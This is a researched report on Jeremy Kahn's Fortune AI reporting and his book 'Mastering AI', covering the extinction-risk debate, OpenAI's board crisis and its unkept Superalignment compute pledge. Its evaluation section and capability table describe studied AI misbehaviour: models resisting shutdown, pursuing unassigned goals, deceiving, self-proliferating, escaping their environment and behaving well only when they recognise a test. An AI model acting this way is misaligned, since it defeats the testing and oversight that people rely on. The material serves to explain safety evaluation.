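# Jeremy Kahn's AI reporting for Fortune and his book "Mastering AI", 2023 to 2024

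## Who is Jeremy Kahn, and how did he cover the dispute over AI risk?

Jeremy Kahn is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for the business magazine Fortune. He began his career there, working at the magazine from 1997 to 2004, and then became managing editor of The New Republic, a political magazine. He reported from New Delhi from 2007 to 2011. He then spent eight years at Bloomberg and returned to Fortune in 2019, according to his staff profile, Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn*. The magazine made him its AI editor in early 2024. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, reported that he would build a small team and that Fortune's AI newsletter would start coming out twice a week. His book "Mastering AI" was published in July 2024.

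The newsletter, *Eye on AI*, is free. Kahn writes most issues and colleagues write the rest. In 2023 a typical issue opened with an essay, followed by news briefs, a research item and a closing reflection. Fortune's page for the newsletter says it covers how AI is "rapidly transforming business". It is written for people who run companies or work in them, so Kahn keeps asking what a rule would cost to follow and which company would gain from it. He had also been explaining safety research to these readers since before the release of ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that made the subject popular. In January 2022, in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) defined alignment as the difficulty of making an AI system do what humans want.

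Three terms recur in the dispute Kahn covered. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single AI system as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks, though in 2023 Kahn used the stricter wording "any cognitive task". Superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

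By the spring of 2023, two camps had formed around that last idea. In May, many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The other camp thought such talk was baseless or, worse, a distraction from harms already under way. Sarah Myers West, who ran the nonprofit AI Now Institute, called a lot of it "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023).

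### The issue of 26 May 2023

Kahn (2023) set out his position on this dispute in a special monthly issue, *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*. He began with the sceptics, some of whom saw the warnings as a ploy by technologists to hype their products and distract regulators. He then listed the present harms himself: software that amplifies racism and sexism, training data taken without consent, underpaid contractors who label that data, secrecy about how the systems work, a large carbon footprint, and companies that use automation to cut jobs and pay.

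He turned to extinction only after this, calling it a concern that was "harder to ignore" than before. He gave three reasons. A 2022 survey had found that about half of AI researchers saw a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google to speak freely. Hinton said that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 had changed his mind, and that people might stumble into dangerous superintelligence at any time in the next two decades. Students in London had also picketed a talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while similar protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind. They wanted OpenAI to stop pursuing AGI until scientists knew how to make it safe, and pointed out that Altman himself had said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". The protests are evidence only of public worry, so the case that AI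 is dangerous depends on the survey and Hinton's statements.

A paper from the day before, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), prompted the issue. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, proposed a way to test AI models for the capacity to do very large harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished tests of dangerous capabilities, which assess whether a model *could* cause extreme harm, from tests of alignment, which assess whether it *would*. Alignment tests check, for example, whether a model pursues goals nobody gave it or resists being shut down. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of causing extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are wrong.

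They named nine capabilities to test for. Kahn went through all nine and told his readers which ones he thought existing models already had.

| Capability | What Shevlane and colleagues include | Kahn on the models of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws in systems, evading detection | Basically present |
| Deception | Building believable falsehoods, impersonating a human | Basically present |
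| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting beliefs, getting people to act against their inclination | Nascent |
| Long-horizon planning | Plans of many steps that adapt to obstacles | Nascent |
| Political strategy | Planning to gain influence among many actors | Listed as a danger |
| Weapons acquisition | Getting hold of weapons or helping to build them | Listed as a danger |
| AI development | Building or improving other AI systems | Listed as a danger |
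| Situational awareness | Telling a test from real use | Listed as a danger |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money, running copies | Listed as a danger |

The first row overstates the case. Shevlane and colleagues presented offensive cyber operations as something *future* systems might be able to carry out, and their description covers a whole operation, including making sound decisions once inside a network. A model that could write some malicious code in 2023 fell well short of that.

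Three groups do the testing. Developers test their own models, because they know them best and have the deepest access. Outside researchers also get access, usually through an online interface. Independent auditors then judge whether a model is safe to release. Before a large training run, developers study smaller models for early warnings. During the run they test at intervals, and a bad enough result should delay or pause it. The model is released in stages and monitored afterwards. Kahn compared this monitoring to the reporting of side effects from approved medicines.

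Kahn's summary is accurate about the release of models but understates the oversight the researchers proposed for training. He wrote that, in their view, internal processes might be enough to govern training, but they said that under mature regulation a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or regulator. Kahn also omitted most of the section on limitations. He mentioned that a model that recognises a test could behave well only for the test, but not that models may have undiscovered abilities, that there may be routes to disaster nobody has thought of, or that passing a test could create false confidence. The researchers called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

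Kahn was more interested in the fact that the paper existed. Rival labs had become secretive, and OpenAI had withheld even basic facts about GPT-4, but their staff were now agreeing on shared tests. He doubted that this cooperation could last without a government-sponsored process, and he called Google's request for legal protection, so that companies could discuss safety without breaching antitrust law, "probably a sensible measure".

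### A nonzero chance

Kahn's own argument takes only a few lines, and it can be laid out as follows:

1. Experts disagree about extinction, and Kahn is "not sure who is right".
2. The chance of extinction, or of another severely negative outcome, may be above zero.
3. If it is, then it is worthwhile to have "at least a few smart people" working on prevention.
4. So some people should do this work, and the labs' cooperation on testing is welcome.

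The third step depends on a comparison that Kahn doesn't state. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that prevention work would remove, and *c* the cost of the work. The work is worth doing if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. Since *L* is enormous and the salaries of a few researchers are small, this can hold even if *p* is very low. The conclusion is therefore hard to reject, but it is also weak. Most sceptics could accept it without changing their minds about anything, because they object to the much larger demand on the attention of regulators and the public.

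The word "nonzero" also does not settle how much effort is right. A nonzero probability might justify a dozen researchers, a licensing agency or a worldwide ban, depending on numbers that Kahn did not supply. Almost any imaginable catastrophe has a nonzero probability, so the word alone cannot rank AI above the others. Two months later, in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge* (Kahn, 2023), he ruled out one extreme, saying that he did not advocate work on controlling superintelligence to the exclusion of action on present harms.

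The gap is apparent at the end of the May issue, where Kahn suggested that "the most sensible thing might be" for the companies to do as the protesters asked and stop, until they understood enough to be sure of safety. Here *c* includes whatever good the more powerful systems would have done, not just a few salaries, and a reader who is unsure whether *p* is a tenth or a millionth cannot judge whether stopping is worth it. Stopping would also be difficult in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which itself argues for a halt, holds that stopping the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Kahn addressed only the companies, although he had described earlier in the same issue how hard they were competing.

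The two passages can be reconciled as a ranking: stopping would perhaps be best, shared tests second, and racing ahead without them worst. Shared tests are plausibly better than racing ahead without them, though they could create false confidence. The argument doesn't give enough support for ranking stopping above shared tests, and Kahn seems to concede this by writing "might".

### What the researchers had been asked

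The survey result was the only figure in Kahn's case. He attributed it to researchers "in some of the most prominent A.I. labs" and said about half of them saw a greater than 10% chance that AI's impact would be extremely bad. But the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) wasn't limited to researchers at prominent labs. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, sent it to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two large machine learning conferences, regardless of where they worked. It received 738 replies, some partial, a response rate of 17%.

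Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, 48% gave at least 10%. Because people answer in round numbers, that differs from the share who gave more than 10%. A quarter gave zero, as Kahn reported, but he left out the median of 5%. He also left out that the figures assume such machines arrive. Extinction was an example of the worst outcome, not its definition. When AI Impacts asked a subset of respondents directly about extinction, the median was again 5%.

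Kahn's headline said that concern was growing, which the survey only partly supports. The median estimate had not changed since 2016, but the share of respondents who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 50% or more had risen from 3% to 9%, according to *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*. Kahn did not use the finding that 69% of respondents in 2022 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. That finding would have supported his conclusion better than the figure he used, because the view is close to what he was arguing for and people can hold it without settling the odds of extinction.

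Later surveys gave similar results. AI Impacts ran a larger one in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction-level outcomes. The direct extinction question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and whose mean was 50.5% before it began. The two groups differed in other ways, and the Harvard question was worded slightly differently, but the gap is a reason to worry about who answers a survey when 83% of those invited do not. There is also some doubt about the respondents' expertise, because the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many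 skilled machine learning researchers had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. "About half of researchers" is therefore decent evidence that the worry is not a fringe one, but poor evidence of how likely the disaster is.

### Licences, pledges and sceptics

Kahn was more decided about regulation. Ten days before the safety issue, Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could, as Cheddar reported, "take that license away". In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed*, Kahn (2023) thought this might be good for the public and would certainly be good for OpenAI. Companies that sell access to private models face competition from open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. A licence would presumably require safeguards, and the maker of an open-source model cannot stop users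 from removing them. Altman told the senators that he did not want to stop the open-source community, but he proposed drawing the line at abilities that open models already had, such as influencing a user's politics.

Kahn also thought the senators had been too easy on Altman. They might have asked why OpenAI learned about risks by releasing products and watching how people used them, which drug and car makers are not allowed to do. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* also judged that Altman "had won the day". Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman next testified, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. That fits Kahn's suspicion that commercial interest motivated the earlier request for regulation, although the later hearing was about competition with China and Altman may have adapted his testimony to his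 audience.

In the issue that Fortune (2023) published on 6 June, Kahn questioned a safety method that OpenAI called process supervision. OpenAI had trained a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with feedback on every step of its reasoning instead of only on the final answer. This produced clearly better results on mathematics problems. Kahn objected that the method might correct faulty logic without curing other faults, such as invented quotations, and that it might suppress originality. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go with the help of a move, the 37th of the second game, that experts took for a blunder. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned only from winning and losing. Kahn argued that a human marking each move would have rejected Move 37, so step-by-step marking would give us systems "well-aligned, but incapable of genius".

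The Go example is vivid, but it applies poorly to mathematics, the case OpenAI tested. A marker can check that a mathematical step follows from the one before, however strange it looks, while nobody can tell whether a strange Go move is good until the game has played out. Kahn's worry is more convincing in fields where judging a step means judging whether it seems promising.

A week later, Kahn (2023) covered the sceptics in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had told reporters in Paris that the idea of accidentally creating a superintelligence that escapes control was "just preposterous". LeCun argued that people "are not stupid enough" to hand great power to systems they have not thoroughly tested. He also compared asking about the safety of superintelligence now to asking in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet,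 which did not yet exist and which careful engineering later made very reliable. Kahn found LeCun "bracing" but considered his company's interests, as he had with Altman. Meta gave its models away, so Kahn thought it was "probably no coincidence" that its scientist opposed licensing. He was harder on the investor Marc Andreessen, whom he accused of using straw men in an essay against the "doomers" and of being too relaxed about present harms.

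Kahn did not press LeCun on either argument, although he had the material to do so. In May he had complained that OpenAI released products first and learned about their dangers afterwards. The turbojet comparison is also flawed, since engineers could learn from engines that failed, but extinction allows no second attempt. LeCun also predicted that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years, but they have not. In November 2026, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the singularity* about technology leaders who believe AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. LeCun still criticizes alarming forecasts, most recently those about mass job losses, as Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*.

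In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Kahn was unimpressed. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already public. The companies agreed to testing partly by "independent experts" without specifying who would choose them, and if a company broke its word, the government could do little except shame it. He saw a particular problem with Meta, which had promised to weigh the security risks before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Once the weights are public, anyone can adjust them and remove the safeguards. Kahn called this "the fundamental problem with open-source A.I.", a view in tension with his sympathy for open-source developers in May.

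What Kahn wrote about enforcement is now partly out of date. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company switched the models off worldwide. In the same article, The Next Web also reported that Meta had just released a flagship model without making it open.

By February 2024, after OpenAI's board had briefly removed Altman, Kahn was comparing European and British regulation of AI. Kahn (2024), in *On AI regulation, the EU and the U.K. set wildly divergent courses*, found it hard to disagree with those who called the European Union's AI Act heavy-handed, and he expected it to slow companies that were already hesitant about AI. He still thought other countries should copy its central idea of stricter rules for riskier uses. Britain had chosen to pass no new law and to let existing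 regulators apply existing ones. Kahn noted drily that Britain and America had done the same with social media. Greene (2024), in *UK Versus EU*, preferred the British approach, arguing that lighter regulation suited the technology at that stage.

Kahn found it ironic that Britain's one exception was the danger he called "most theoretical". The government was spending £100 million on an AI Safety Institute to design tests for the most advanced models. Yet in May 2023 he had asked for something very similar, with some capable people working at modest cost on a risk that nobody could rule out. He ended by guessing that the United States might find the middle ground between Britain and the EU. According to Fortune (2026), US vetting of new frontier models was still voluntary as of August 2026, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

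## What did Kahn report about OpenAI's board crisis and its safety pledge?

Kahn was reporting on OpenAI's finances months before he wrote about its safety tests. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described how the company had almost abandoned the chatbot because test users didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build specialist bots but ran into trouble, partly because it lacked data, so it released the general version to see what the public would do with it.

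The feature's financial details came from documents that Fortune had seen. For 2022, OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million, not counting employee stock options. Computing and data would cost it $416.45 million, staff another $89.31 million, and its remaining operations $38.75 million. Those three expenses add up to $544.5 million, so the stated loss seems to leave out the revenue. Subtracting the revenue gives a loss of about $515 million.

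The documents also set out how OpenAI would share any profits. Once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would take 75% until it had recovered the $13 billion it was investing, then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees would take another 49% until they had made about $150 billion. After that, all these shares would pass to OpenAI's nonprofit. Kahn concluded that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until it had earned those sums.

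Evidence from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI supports the $92 billion figure. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission, and a court in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a $92 billion return in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. A footnote mentioned a 20% annual increase from 2025. At that rate, $92 billion becomes about $191 billion after four years, so the loan Kahn described could have been about twice as large as he knew.

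Kahn also quoted a former employee who said that OpenAI's talk of safety often seemed "just a fig leaf for business concerns". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who would vote to fire Altman ten months later, denied this and told Kahn that the amount of safety work kept increasing.

### The crisis and the "time bomb"

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but on Sunday the board confirmed that he would not return and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft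 to lead a new research team, as Fortune (2023) reported on Monday. OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Sutskever said he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

Kahn published his analysis on the Sunday morning, while the outcome was still open. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, argued that Nadella held the trump cards even though Microsoft had no seat on the board. OpenAI then had a capped-profit structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a business whose investors could earn only limited returns. The earliest investors could make up to 100 times their money, and later ones less. Kahn described three layers:

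| Body | Who owned it | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | No one | Its board, with six seats |
| Holding company | The nonprofit, employees and venture investors | The nonprofit, through another company |
| Operating business | The holding company, with Microsoft as a minority investor | The holding company, as majority owner |

The board formally answered to no investor, but Kahn argued that its independence had ended in practice in 2019. Training ever-larger models cost far more than donors would give, particularly after Musk left and withdrew his $1 billion pledge. Altman designed the capped-profit structure to attract investors without surrendering control to them, but he then got most of the money and computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore pressure the board without having any formal rights over it. Kahn wrote that the structure was "basically a time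 bomb" from the first Microsoft deal onwards.

To support this, Kahn wrote that Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI. He cited a Semafor report that it had delivered only a fraction of that money. Quartz (2026) later broke the total into $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Kahn also noted that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, and that it ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. Because AI chips were scarce, it could not easily move to another supplier. Nadella could threaten to cut off computing power and withhold the next payment, and these measures would hurt OpenAI before its lawyers could get to court.

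Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry whom Kahn had quoted in January, called this a "brilliant analysis" in *No one person should be trusted here* and said it would merit "endless rereading" if OpenAI ended up blowing up the world. But his own emphasis was different. He wrote that employees and investors both had a stake in the business and had together set about undoing the board's decision.

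### What brought Altman back

Altman returned and most of the directors who had fired him left, much as Kahn had thought possible. But Microsoft's known actions that weekend do not match the threat he stressed. Nadella offered jobs, and The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the firing Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially much of the staff. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

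Cutting off OpenAI's chips and money would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and during the crisis he was trying to reassure customers that their services would continue. A job offer put the same pressure on the board, because OpenAI would be worth little without its researchers, and Microsoft stood to gain them if the board refused to give way.

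Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff put pressure on the board only if the staff were willing to leave. Kahn noted that OpenAI's other investors were threatening to pull out of a share sale that would have valued the company at $86 billion, and that employees who hoped to get rich from it might quit. But he gave this much less weight than Microsoft's control over money and chips, though the staff's willingness to leave probably mattered most. Microsoft's computing power did help by making its offer credible. But even if OpenAI had bought its computing from several suppliers, the board might have lost to the same revolt, as long as one rich company was ready to hire everyone.

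Kahn's broader claim, that Microsoft had influence without a seat, has held up better. His Fortune colleague Jones (2023) reported during the crisis, in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, that Nadella expected a bigger role in how OpenAI was run. In text messages shown at the trial, Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board with Altman, and GeekWire reported that Microsoft's technology chief answered one name with a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that OpenAI had asked for his views and could have ignored them. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman said on a podcast that California Insider quoted from the trial that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work".

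Some details of the analysis were wrong. Kahn wrote that all six board members had to have no financial interest in the business. The rule OpenAI (2019) set when it created the structure was looser. It allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes, but barred those directors from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Kahn had reported the $540 million loss as a projection in January, but in November he stated it as fact. He also wrote that revenue of $1 billion in 2023 would be ten times what OpenAI had expected, but it would be five times the $200 million forecast he had reported in January.

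He also cited Anthropic, the rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, as an example of a simpler design. He called it a "B Corporation", but it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. "B Corp" is a certification that a private nonprofit awards to companies. The duties Kahn described fit the legal form, so his error was mainly in the name. He reported that venture investors had one seat on Anthropic's board, and that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial interest in the company, would be able to choose a majority of the directors within four years.

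### Why the board acted, and what OpenAI became

Kahn's analysis covered who had power over the board but not why the directors had acted. Several of them gave their reasons at the trial. Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause and said the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns, Newsday reported. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. Tasha McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and doubted that the nonprofit had meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes for safety were rising, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati, who was not a director, said Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

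Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on their merits.

This testimony points to a weakness that Kahn's account missed. A part-time board gets most of its information about a company from the chief executive. If the directors can't rely on what he tells them, they can't oversee him, regardless of who supplies the computing power.

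OpenAI replaced the structure in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the deal closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft's share had been 32%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The limits on investors' returns are gone. Profits above those limits would have gone to the nonprofit, which now gains only in proportion to its shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

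The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to overrule the company they would have to overrule their own decisions. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft. It agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but a later amendment lets it offer its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, GeekWire reported. The specific risk Kahn described is therefore mostly gone, but his question about whether a nonprofit can in practice overrule a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars is still open.

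### The Superalignment team

The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace both the board conflict and a later wave of resignations to OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a business. The resignations came from the Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models.

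Sutskever never came back to work after the crisis. He and Leike both announced their departures in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and giving them other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

On 21 May, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never kept the promise. About six sources familiar with the team's work told him that its share of OpenAI's compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published a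 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former staff who criticised it risked losing their shares. Kahn did not report how much compute the team had received, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to him. Even so, the central claim is well supported, because the sources agreed on it and others said much the same under their own names. Leike was one of them, and another former employee, Saunders (2024), told senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

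The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that it got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever was no longer there to argue for the team, while one said that the team had been short of chips from the start. Both accounts can be true. But if the shortage began before the crisis in November, the crisis was not its original cause, and OpenAI was failing to honour the pledge even while Sutskever had his full influence.

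### What did OpenAI owe?

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might mean 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the commitment left to the end. To illustrate how much these readings differ with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and then doubled its total use annually. Each percentage is a share of all the compute OpenAI uses that year.

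| Year | OpenAI's total use | 20 units a year | Even schedule | Back-loaded schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 2 (2%) |
| 2024–25 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 2 (1%) |
| 2025–26 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| 2026–27 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Four years | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

OpenAI's words most naturally mean a total of 20 units, because the company promised a fifth of a fixed amount, spread over four years. On that reading, the pledge is little more than 1% of the compute the company uses over the period. Few people understood it that way. The podcast host Rob Wiblin described it as "over 20% of their computational resources", and Kahn's headline dropped the words "to date", although his article quoted them. Leike was more careful in his interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*,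 where he spoke of "20% of the compute secured so far".

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% "of the company's compute". Tech Brew repeated the range without saying what it was a percentage of, which makes it look directly comparable to the promised 20%. But the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the reported figure is a share of the company's total compute.

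In the example, 1% to 2% of the first year's total is 1 or 2 units, well below the 5 units of the even schedule but close to the back-loaded one, so the figure alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. Other details in the investigation make it hard to believe that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. This fits with a source telling Kahn that the shortage existed from the start. A researcher said that most of the team's compute was on the oldest chips, though OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI also disbanded the team within a year, so the team could not receive a larger share later.

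However, OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, so Kahn was not quite right to call it a commitment to the team. That summer, after a group of senators asked about the pledge in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied publicly that the company would continue to uphold its 20% promise over multiple years, for what NDTV called "safety-related research". That purpose is broader than the original one. In 2023 OpenAI had described the Superalignment work as an addition to its efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer, and if those efforts count too, the 20% is much easier to reach. The four years run until the middle of 2027, so if the pledge allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute late in that period, most of it would only now be falling due.

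## What does "Mastering AI" say the dangers are, and has the evidence borne it out?

In *Debunking AI myths*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, Kahn recalled that people told him he should write a book after his feature on ChatGPT appeared in January 2023. He wanted the book to be broad. *Mastering AI* (Kahn, 2024) starts with the history of the field, then moves from the individual mind to friendships, jobs, companies and the economy. Later chapters cover education, art, science, the climate, democracy and war. Human extinction comes last and gets 15 of about 250 pages.

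In *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, the newsletter issue that launched the book, Kahn (2024) listed the people he had interviewed. They included Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and dozens of startup founders, economists, philosophers, writers and artists. When an interviewer at the launch event, which Fortune (2024) filmed, asked whether he trusted the leaders of the AI companies, he answered, "No, and none of us should." He didn't think they were bad people, but they ran companies that had to make a profit.

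Kahn argues in "Mastering AI" that AI will do more good than harm only if companies design it carefully and governments regulate it. He calls this a "narrow path", and thinks AI leaves less time to find it than earlier inventions did because it affects almost every industry at once and people are adopting it unusually fast. The thesis as a whole is hard to test, because Kahn could explain a good outcome by saying that society kept to the path and a bad one by saying that it strayed. His specific claims about how AI causes harm are easier to check.

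Kahn expects large benefits from AI. It would raise productivity, give every student a personal tutor, and help scientists find drugs and fit treatments to a patient's DNA. He also expects "copilots", AI assistants built for a particular profession, to let less qualified people do professional work. His example is a bookkeeper with a two-year degree who takes on some of the accounting for public companies, which are short of accountants. He even sees some hope for democracy, because researchers found that a chatbot instructed to argue against conspiracy theories could weaken people's belief in them for months.

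### How the harm would come about

In *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future*, a summary of the book, Kahn calls the threat to the human mind the biggest risk AI poses. The brain strengthens the pathways it uses and lets the others weaken, so drivers who follow GPS pay less attention to their surroundings, and people who can search for a fact don't memorise it. Chatbots extend this effect to analysis. Kahn told MIT Sloan Management Review that the links in search results prompt readers to ask where a claim came from, while a chatbot gives them a finished answer. He also fears people will stop writing. Writers often find holes in an argument when they set it out in full, and someone who gives a chatbot a few bullet points to expand skips that step.

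Social skills could weaken in a similar way. A chatbot has no needs, rarely challenges its user and puts up with abuse, so talking to one is poor practice for dealing with people, and some users may come to prefer chatbots. Kahn described how users of Replika, a companion app, felt bereft when the company stopped its chatbots from doing erotic role play. Their reaction is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots, but not that they get worse at friendship. Kahn told Masters of Scale that studies had compared having a chatbot with having nobody, and that lonely people seemed to benefit. He did not think anyone had studied what happens when a person who already has friends starts using a chatbot as well.

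Kahn is less gloomy about jobs than many, and at the launch he called mass unemployment "a complete red herring". He worries instead that if companies use AI as a direct substitute for workers, the economy will still grow, but wages will suffer and the gains will go to few people. Companies that already have the most data and know how to use AI will pull further ahead. Workers in shops and warehouses may also lose control over their day. Kahn described scheduling software that puts an employee on the night shift because he is slightly more productive then, regardless of the effect on his health.

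Kahn argues that AI worsens fraud and misinformation by making convincing falsehoods, including cloned voices and fake video, cheap to produce in bulk, and that fact-checkers can't keep up. He also worries that companies or political parties will pay to influence what chatbots tell people.

Kahn is partly concerned that the United States and China could race to reach AGI. In an interview with the software company Alation in autumn 2024, he said that people around Donald Trump saw AI as a zero-sum contest with China and might back a government project to get there first. He also thinks AI makes total war, in which whole societies take part, more likely. If autonomous weapons replace soldiers at the front, there are fewer people there to hit, so each side has more reason to attack the other's leaders, factories and chip production. But armies bombed factories and capitals long before AI, so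 autonomous weapons would strengthen an existing incentive.

### Hidden bias in chatbots

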